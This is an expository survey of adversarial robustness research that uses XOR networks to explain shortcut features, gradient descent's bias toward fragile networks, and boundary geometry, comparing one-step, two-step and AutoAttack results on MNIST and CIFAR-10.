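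### When another input gives away the answer

Extra inputs can also carry information about the label. If a third input is 0.1 at the XOR corners with label 1 and 0 at the others, the flat boundary x₃ = 0.05 separates the classes, so the network can classify the corners without computing XOR. But each corner is then only 0.05 from the boundary, a tenth of its distance from the cross. Salvatore and colleagues discuss a related explanation of adversarial examples by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people can't perceive.

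LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a shortcut that is usually right. Their inputs are d values of −1 or +1, and the label is the XOR of the first two. The third input agrees with the label except in a share λ of cases, and the rest are random. A network with four ReLU units can compute XOR from these inputs as

½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

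Its boundary is exactly the cross, since the two absolute values are equal only when x₁ or x₂ is 0.

The network learns the shortcut first because the third input is correlated with the label on its own, so its weights grow from the first few steps. XOR depends on two inputs together, and the initial gradient towards it is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. Once the shortcut classifies most points confidently, those points contribute little to the gradient, and the network stops learning XOR. If exceptions become rare fast enough as d grows, accuracy goes to 1 on points where the shortcut is right and to 0 on the exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data to learn XOR in the absence of the shortcut.

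With more exceptions, XOR can catch up. In simulations with 100 inputs, some hidden units switched to XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut. A simplified calculation for one hidden unit gives XOR a growth rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of exceptions. This rate is about four times as high with 10% exceptions as with 1%.

A shortcut of this kind can have a boundary as far from the data as the cross would be. For example, a network that uses only the third input has its boundary at x₃ = 0. It is still vulnerable, because an attacker can change x₃ freely without affecting the correct label.

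With many inputs, a network can also fit XOR data without learning XOR. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies clusters with XOR labels, a fixed fraction of which are deliberately wrong. After one training step, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but does little better than chance on new data. At that stage it acts as a linear classifier, which could not fit XOR with only two inputs. It learns features that work on new data later in training. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) finds a sharp transition between near-optimal and poor results on new data, depending on the sample size, signal strength, noise and dimension.

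### Does gradient descent choose fragile networks?

Several proofs show that gradient descent can end at a fragile network when a robust one exists. Most of them analyse gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on points that are nearly at right angles to one another, which requires more inputs than training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new data drawn from clusters. Only the cluster centres then have to be nearly at right angles, so the number of training points can be large.

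The attack moves a point slightly away from every cluster centre of its own class and slightly towards every centre of the other. With k clusters, the effect on the output grows in proportion to k, while the Euclidean length of the move grows only as √k. This is the linear argument with clusters in place of pixels. If the centres have length √d and the classes are balanced, an attack of order √(d/k) succeeds, although another network would withstand moves of order √d.

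Neither proof covers XOR. With inputs of −1 and +1, the corners (1,1) and (−1,−1) lie in exactly opposite directions from the origin, and the theorem of Frei and colleagues excludes such pairs. A plane also has at most two directions at right angles to each other, so combining many small effects in this way needs more dimensions.

Training can be slow to reach the best margin even with a single input. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) train two ReLU units on two points, at −1 and 1, so the best boundary is at 0. Under gradient descent the boundary converges to 0, but its distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps. The boundary is at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where the numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights and the denominator grows logarithmically. If the constant is 0.5 and the step size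 is 1, the boundary is off by about 0.07 after a thousand steps and 0.04 after a million. At a million steps the margin is 96% of the best possible, so slow convergence doesn't always mean a fragile network.

Smorodinsky and colleagues also cite Min and Vidal, who proved that gradient flow finds robust networks for clustered data if the hidden units use a polynomial version of ReLU. So a trained network with many inputs isn't necessarily fragile.

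### Is high dimension enough by itself?

Some proofs don't involve training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) considers convolutional networks with random weights. With high probability, the output's absolute value is at most a constant a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the input. Following the gradient over that distance changes the output by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign. The distance is fixed and can be much smaller than the length of the input vector.

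Melamed and colleagues point out that proofs about random networks may not apply to trained networks, because trained networks aren't random. In the embedded XOR network, however, the frozen weights stay random after training.

Other explanations rely on the geometry of high-dimensional space, where most of a region's volume lies close to its edge. For example, suppose a classifier rounds each of d inputs to 0 or 1 and returns the parity, the many-input version of XOR. The probability that a random point is within 0.1 of the boundary is 1 − 0.8^d, which is 36% for two inputs, 89% for ten and almost 99% for twenty. However many inputs there are, every corner is still 0.5 from the boundary. Shamir and colleagues object to geometric explanations in general because real data may lie far from the edges even if random points don't.

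Salvatore and colleagues study the dimension of the regions a network assigns to each class, rather than the dimension of the input space. They count the directions in which a region spreads out, and find that an image network's region for a class has vastly more dimensions than the natural images of that class. A region that fills nearly the whole space is close to every point, so a small change can move any image into it. They conclude that a network can't be robust until its regions have about as few dimensions as the natural classes.

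Embedded XOR is a counterexample to the strict form of this claim. If we add 782 inputs with weights of 0 to the hand-made four-unit network with the cross-shaped boundary, its class 1 region is unrestricted along those inputs. By the claim's measure, the region then spreads over more than 750 dimensions, although the class itself consists of two points. Yet the network has a margin of 0.5 at every corner, the most any classifier can guarantee. This question can't arise in a two-input network, because every confident class region fills a two-dimensional patch.

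## Which findings from XOR networks have held in larger networks?

Hidden layers also enlarge areas near decision boundaries in image networks, and recalculating an attack's direction halfway through fools up to about five percentage points more images. A small gradient still doesn't mean a large margin in larger networks. The grid of level curves and transverse curves is harder to extend. In a sigmoid network with ten classes, tests found no surfaces that could replace the transverse curves.

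### Enlarged areas near boundaries

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits. It classified more than 95% of training and test images correctly within 200 epochs. Its input space has 784 dimensions, so they measured the volume element along straight lines between pairs of images. Each point on the line between images A and B is an image (1 − t)A + tB, whose pixels are weighted averages of the corresponding pixels in A and B.

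Before training, the volume element varied along these lines without a clear pattern. After training, it was largest near the middle, roughly where the predicted digit changed, and smaller near the real images. Among blends of three images (a 7, a 6 and a 1), the volume element was also large near the equal blend, where several boundaries meet.

Blends at the middle of a line also look least like real digits, so the enlargement there could come from how artificial they are. A test on a larger network helps rule this out. When Zavatone-Veth and colleagues blended three correctly classified images of the same class, the network did not enlarge the area between them, although these blends are just as artificial. The enlargement did appear near misplaced boundaries, so it seems to depend on where the network changes its prediction.

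The larger network was ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, trained for 500 epochs on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. An image has 3,072 input values, but the last hidden layer has only 512. At least 2,560 input directions therefore leave that layer unchanged to first order, and the usual volume element is zero. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues instead took the square root of the product of the metric's nonzero eigenvalues. This quantity was again largest near the decision boundaries, both on lines from a horse to a frog and in blends of a horse, a frog and a car.

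They also measured the volume element after each of the network's four blocks of layers. The contrast between the boundary and the real images was weakest after the first block and strongest after the last. A small network with three hidden layers, trained to separate points on either side of a wavy line, showed the same increase with depth. A network with a single hidden layer can't show this increase.

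The smooth theory doesn't cover ReLU units, because their slope jumps at zero. The volume element is constant within each linear piece of a ReLU network but can differ between pieces. In a ResNet-34 with ReLUs, these values followed much the same pattern as in the smooth network.

The training method matters more. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also trained networks on images without class labels, using two methods, Barlow Twins and SimCLR. They fitted a linear classifier to the features learned with Barlow Twins and found enlarged areas near the classifier's boundaries. They saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, and suspect this is because SimCLR rescales the features, which may make ordinary distances between them unsuitable.

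All these pictures show only one or two dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. To look beyond straight lines, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used ambiguous digits made with a generative model, and found larger volume elements on average than for clean test digits. They didn't try to measure the hidden layer's intrinsic curvature on MNIST. With two inputs, this curvature is a single number at each point, but with 784 it has about 31 billion independent components.

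### What enlarged areas mean for an attacker

The volume element is hard to interpret when it combines many directions. If the hidden layer stretches both directions of the plane by 1% more, the volume element rises by 2%. With 512 directions, the same 1% increase in each multiplies it by 1.01⁵¹², or about 160. A tall peak near an image network's boundary can therefore come from a small change in each direction, but an attacker needs only one direction with a large effect.

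Zavatone-Veth and colleagues did not run attacks on these networks. They leave open whether enlarging areas near boundaries helps a network classify new images, and they note that it could also make the network too sensitive to small changes. So the XOR finding has held as a description of the hidden layer, but these tests don't link it to margin size.

### The two-step attack on images

Tron and colleagues tested attacks on a network trained on MNIST, with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and two fully connected layers. They tried both ReLU and sigmoid units, and ran similar experiments on CIFAR-10. As on XOR, the one-step attack moves straight along the most sensitive direction, and the two-step attack recalculates that direction after using 60% of the budget.

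They also ran AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a standard test of robustness by combining four existing attacks. The table gives fooling rates for the MNIST network with ReLU units and for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Budget | One-step | Two-step | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 30.9% | 34.9% | 38.6% |
| MNIST | 1.5 | 61.4% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
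| MNIST | 2.0 | 82.0% | 86.2% | 90.9% |
| MNIST | 3.0 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 42.8% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 80.9% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 91.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 95.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |

The budgets are Euclidean lengths. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, a budget of 1.5 changes each pixel by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two-step attack beat the one-step attack at every budget in the tables. Its largest leads were 5.2 percentage points on MNIST with ReLU units, 4.4 on MNIST with sigmoid units and about 5.3 on CIFAR-10. A lead of 5.2 points is 520 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, so chance in the choice of images can't explain it. The tables don't show how much the lead varies between training runs.

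The gain can also be measured as the extra budget the one-step attack would need to catch up. It would need about 8% more at a budget of 1.5 on MNIST with ReLU units, and about 24% more at a budget of 0.6 on CIFAR-10.

### Three ranges of budget

Tron and colleagues divide the MNIST results into three ranges by budget. At small budgets, the path hardly bends and recalculating the direction makes little difference. At medium budgets, the correction matters and is still accurate, and the lead is largest. At large budgets, they say, the approximation behind the two steps breaks down.

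The numbers support the first two parts of this explanation better than the last. The two-step attack's lead has to shrink at large budgets because both attacks' success rates approach 100%, so counting the images that survive is more informative. With ReLU units and a budget of 1.5, 38.6% of images survive the one-step attack and 33.4% survive the two-step attack, about an eighth fewer. With a budget of 3, the figures are 3.0% and 1.5%, so the two-step attack leaves half as many. By this measure, its advantage is larger at the larger budget, and there is no sign that the second step has stopped working.

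On XOR, overshooting probably explained much of the two-step attack's advantage near the centre, and it made the fooling rates collapse at larger budgets. On both image datasets, the rates kept rising over the budgets in the tables, which suggests that overshooting matters less there. Attacks may still overshoot on some images, but only a one-step attack that can stop early would show how many.

### Did both attacks have the same budget?

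The question about step lengths on XOR also applies to larger networks. Tron's slides for his October 2025 thesis defence again use the rule with squares, which allows a path of up to 1.4ε for a budget of ε.

The published fooling rates fit the published algorithm, in which the two step lengths add up to ε, better than a version in which they add up to 1.4ε. At small budgets the direction should barely change between steps, so a path of 1.4ε would do about as well as a one-step attack with a 40% larger budget. For the MNIST network with ReLU units, a one-step attack with a budget of 0.7 would fool roughly 16% of images, judging from its rates at 0.5 and 1.0. The two-step attack with a budget of 0.5 fooled only 9.3%, close to the one-step attack's 8.8% at the same budget, so a longer path doesn't seem to explain the two-step attack's lead.

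### AutoAttack

AutoAttack did better than the two-step attack at mid-range budgets, by up to 5.0 points on MNIST with ReLU units, 6.1 on MNIST with sigmoid units and 2.4 on CIFAR-10. Tron and colleagues say in their abstract that their two-step attack is more efficient at all budgets, but according to their tables this is true only in comparison with the one-step attack.

AutoAttack also uses far more computation. Some of its parts take 100 steps, whereas the two-step attack calculates the metric twice. Each calculation requires about ten gradients, one for each class, so the whole attack needs about twenty gradients and two eigenvectors. Tron and colleagues present the two-step attack as a way to study geometry and don't claim that it is the strongest available.

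At small budgets, the two-step attack fooled the networks on more images than AutoAttack did, by as much as 2.5 percentage points on MNIST with sigmoid units and 3.7 on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because AutoAttack is a standard test. If both attacks kept to the same budget, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that the two-step attack found, including those for at least 180 MNIST images with sigmoid units and a budget of 0.5. Comparing the two attacks image by image would show whether these are real misses or a difference in how the programs count.

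For the same Euclidean budget, AutoAttack usually made a larger change to the pixel it altered most. Tron and colleagues think this might make its changes easier for people to notice.

### How curved are the boundaries of deep networks?

In the plane, a decision boundary is a curve with one curvature at each point. With n inputs, it has n − 1 principal curvatures, which describe how sharply it bends in different directions. An MNIST network's boundary has 783 of them, so a two-dimensional slice through the input space shows the bending in only one direction.

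Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied how depth affects bending in networks with random weights. The main quantity in their theory is

χ = σ_w² · average of φ′(h)²

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function, h is the weighted sum entering a unit, and σ_w² is the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of units in the previous layer. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by about χ. If χ is below 1, nearby inputs move together as they pass through the network. If χ is above 1, they move apart, and Poole and colleagues call the network chaotic.

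In a chaotic network, each layer lengthens a curve of inputs by a factor of about √χ. With χ = 2, ten layers make it about 32 times as long. Stretching reduces the curvature, just as a larger circle bends less, but the S-shaped activation function adds new bends at each layer, so the curvature settles at a constant value. Since the length still grows exponentially, so does the total angle through which the curve turns.

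A single hidden layer can't do this. Poole and colleagues prove that the length of the curve's image in the hidden layer is at most proportional to the number of hidden units. With sigmoid units, the image of a straight line across the input plane can be no longer than the number of units, so in a two-unit XOR network its length is at most 2.

Poole and colleagues then placed a flat decision boundary in the last layer and numerically calculated its shape in the input space. Some of the boundary's principal curvatures there grew exponentially with the number of layers. The weights were random, so the result shows that depth can make a boundary highly curved, but not how curved the boundaries of trained image networks are. They suggest using random networks as a baseline for studying trained ones.

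### Would less curvature make a network more robust?

On his defence slides, Tron proposes training networks to have low curvature as a possible route to robustness. XOR gives a reason for caution, because forcing the curvature to zero would rule out the best boundary, the cross. The cross allows wider margins than a pure band, which has no curvature, but it needs bent level curves in a smooth network.

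Low curvature would also bring the one-step and two-step attacks closer together, because the attack direction would hardly change between steps. This could happen without any increase in the margins, so testing whether such training makes a network more robust would require measuring its margins or attacking it with many steps.

### Level sets with ten classes

In a ten-class digit network, the Fisher metric has at most nine sensitive directions out of 784. All ten probabilities therefore stay constant along level sets that have at least 775 dimensions at typical points. These level sets correspond to the level curves of the XOR network.

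Smooth networks of this kind still have level sets, but they may have no equivalent of the transverse curves. With two classes, each point has only one sensitive direction, and following it always traces a curve. With ten classes, the equivalent would be a nine-dimensional surface that contains all the sensitive directions at each of its points. Such surfaces exist only if the way these directions change from point to point satisfies an integrability condition.

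The test is to move a short distance along one sensitive direction, then along another, then back along the first and back along the second. The path usually doesn't end exactly where it started. For very short moves, the Lie bracket of the two directions describes this gap. If a surface of the right kind exists, the gap lies within it and must be a combination of the nine sensitive directions. Otherwise, the gap points in a direction that no combination of the nine can produce.

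Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, calculated these brackets at 100 random points for networks trained on MNIST.

| Hidden units | Sensitive directions | Dimensions after adding the brackets |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 9 |
| GeLU | 9 | 44.84 on average |
| sigmoid | 9 | 45 |

Nine directions form 36 pairs, and 9 + 36 = 45, so every pair in the sigmoid network added a new direction. The nine-dimensional surfaces therefore don't exist in that network. The transverse curves in pictures of sigmoid XOR networks depend on there being only two classes.

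ReLU networks do have such surfaces because the gradients of the ten class scores are constant within each linear piece, so the sensitive directions span the same nine-dimensional subspace at every point in it. Where two pieces meet, this subspace can change abruptly, and the smooth theory no longer applies. Tron and Fioresi's proof that singular points take up no volume also covers these boundaries, so almost every input has a small neighbourhood where the theory works. An attack that moves a noticeable distance may still cross many boundaries.

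In a ReLU network, the sheet bends only at the kinks between linear pieces. The two-step attack can still turn inside a piece, because the most sensitive direction within the sheet depends on the current class probabilities. The attack gained at least as much with ReLU units as with sigmoid units, so it doesn't need smoothly bending surfaces to work. Recalculating the direction is useful whenever that direction changes, whether or not the sheet bends.

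### Low sensitivity at the training data

In the XOR network above, the Fisher metric's eigenvalue was far smaller at the corners than on the boundary. Tron and Fioresi found a similar contrast in a convolutional network they had trained on MNIST to 98% accuracy. They calculated the eigenvalues at 10,000 points from each of several datasets of 28 by 28 grey images.

| Images | Median largest eigenvalue |
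|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0008 |
| handwritten letters | 1.2 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 2.2 |
| clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in grey | 4.7 |
| random noise | 15 |

The median was more than a thousand times smaller for digits than for letters. In a network with random weights, the digits didn't stand out in this way, so the difference comes from training.

Tron and Fioresi describe it as a drop in the number of sensitive directions near the training data. The drop is only approximate because, as they show, softmax probabilities are never exactly zero and so can't remove a direction completely. The eigenvalues are small because the network is confident, and a computer may treat the smallest ones as zero, which lowers the calculated rank. At the singular point in the XOR picture, by contrast, the gradient is exactly zero, and the point is far from all four corners.

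A small eigenvalue is no better a guide to the margin on images than on XOR. With an eigenvalue of 0.0008, a move of length 1.5 should produce a divergence of only about 0.0009. Lowering the predicted class's probability from near certainty to one half takes a divergence of about 0.69, so the local estimate suggests that the move is harmless. But the one-step attack of Tron and colleagues fooled their network on 61% of images with a budget of 1.5. The comparison is rough because their ReLU network was not the one that gave the eigenvalue, though it had the same number of convolutional and fully connected layers. Still, the estimated divergence is several hundred times smaller than 0.69.

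### The dispute over saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli's 2017 dispute with Brendel and Bethge over saturated networks centered on the same mistake of treating a small gradient as evidence of a large margin.

The idea behind the defence came from the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many small changes add up in a nearly linear network. If linearity is the problem, pushing units into the flat parts of their activation functions might solve it. One could do this by penalising the network's gradients directly. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), however, such a penalty lowers accuracy on ordinary images and is hard to compute for large networks. Nayebi and Ganguli instead added to the loss

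λ Σ φ_c(hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the weighted sum entering unit i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and φ_c(h) is the distance from h to the nearest value at which the activation function is flat. For a ReLU, which is flat below zero, this is h when h is positive and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid is never exactly flat, so it needs an approximate version.

The survey reports that the penalty helped against both simple attacks and attacks that take many steps. Nayebi and Ganguli had run one such attack for 1,000 iterations. But taking more steps doesn't strengthen an attack if the gradient is zero at every step. Another survey from the same year, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), does include Brendel and Bethge's objection. They also point out that attacks that don't use gradients may succeed where gradient-based ones fail.

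The two-unit XOR network shows how saturation can stop an attack without widening any margin. Multiplying the output unit's weights and bias by six in solution #1 of Yang and colleagues leaves the boundary in place, but raises the output unit's weighted sum at (0,1) from about 3.35 to 20. In single precision, the output then rounds to exactly 1, so the calculated slope is zero and a gradient attack doesn't move the input. The boundary is still only 0.37 away, and the gradient of the weighted sum, which has a length of about 20, still gives the right direction for an attack.

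The gradient keeps its sign at (0,0) because single precision can represent the output there, which is about 0.000000001, whereas it rounds a number that close to 1 to exactly 1. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would therefore work from (0,0) and fail from (0,1), even though neither margin has changed. Attacking the weighted sum instead of the output avoids the problem at both corners.

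### Cost and larger models

These methods have been limited to fairly small networks by the amount of computation they need. ResNet-34 was the largest model that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues could handle, and Tron and colleagues describe their networks as relatively small. Their way of calculating the Fisher metric takes about one gradient per class. That is easy with ten classes, but a language model would need tens of thousands of gradients because it chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from that many possibilities.

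Finding only the most sensitive direction can take much less computation. One can start with a random direction v, multiply it by the metric G, rescale the result to length 1 and repeat. Automatic differentiation can calculate each product Gv without building the whole matrix or taking a separate gradient for every class. Tron and colleagues suggest faster versions of this procedure as future work.

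Text also needs a different definition of a small change, because a token can only be replaced by another token, while a pixel can become slightly brighter. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. One could calculate the metric for those numbers, but most small changes to them would give points that don't correspond to any token, much as most points in the XOR square don't correspond to any row of the truth table.
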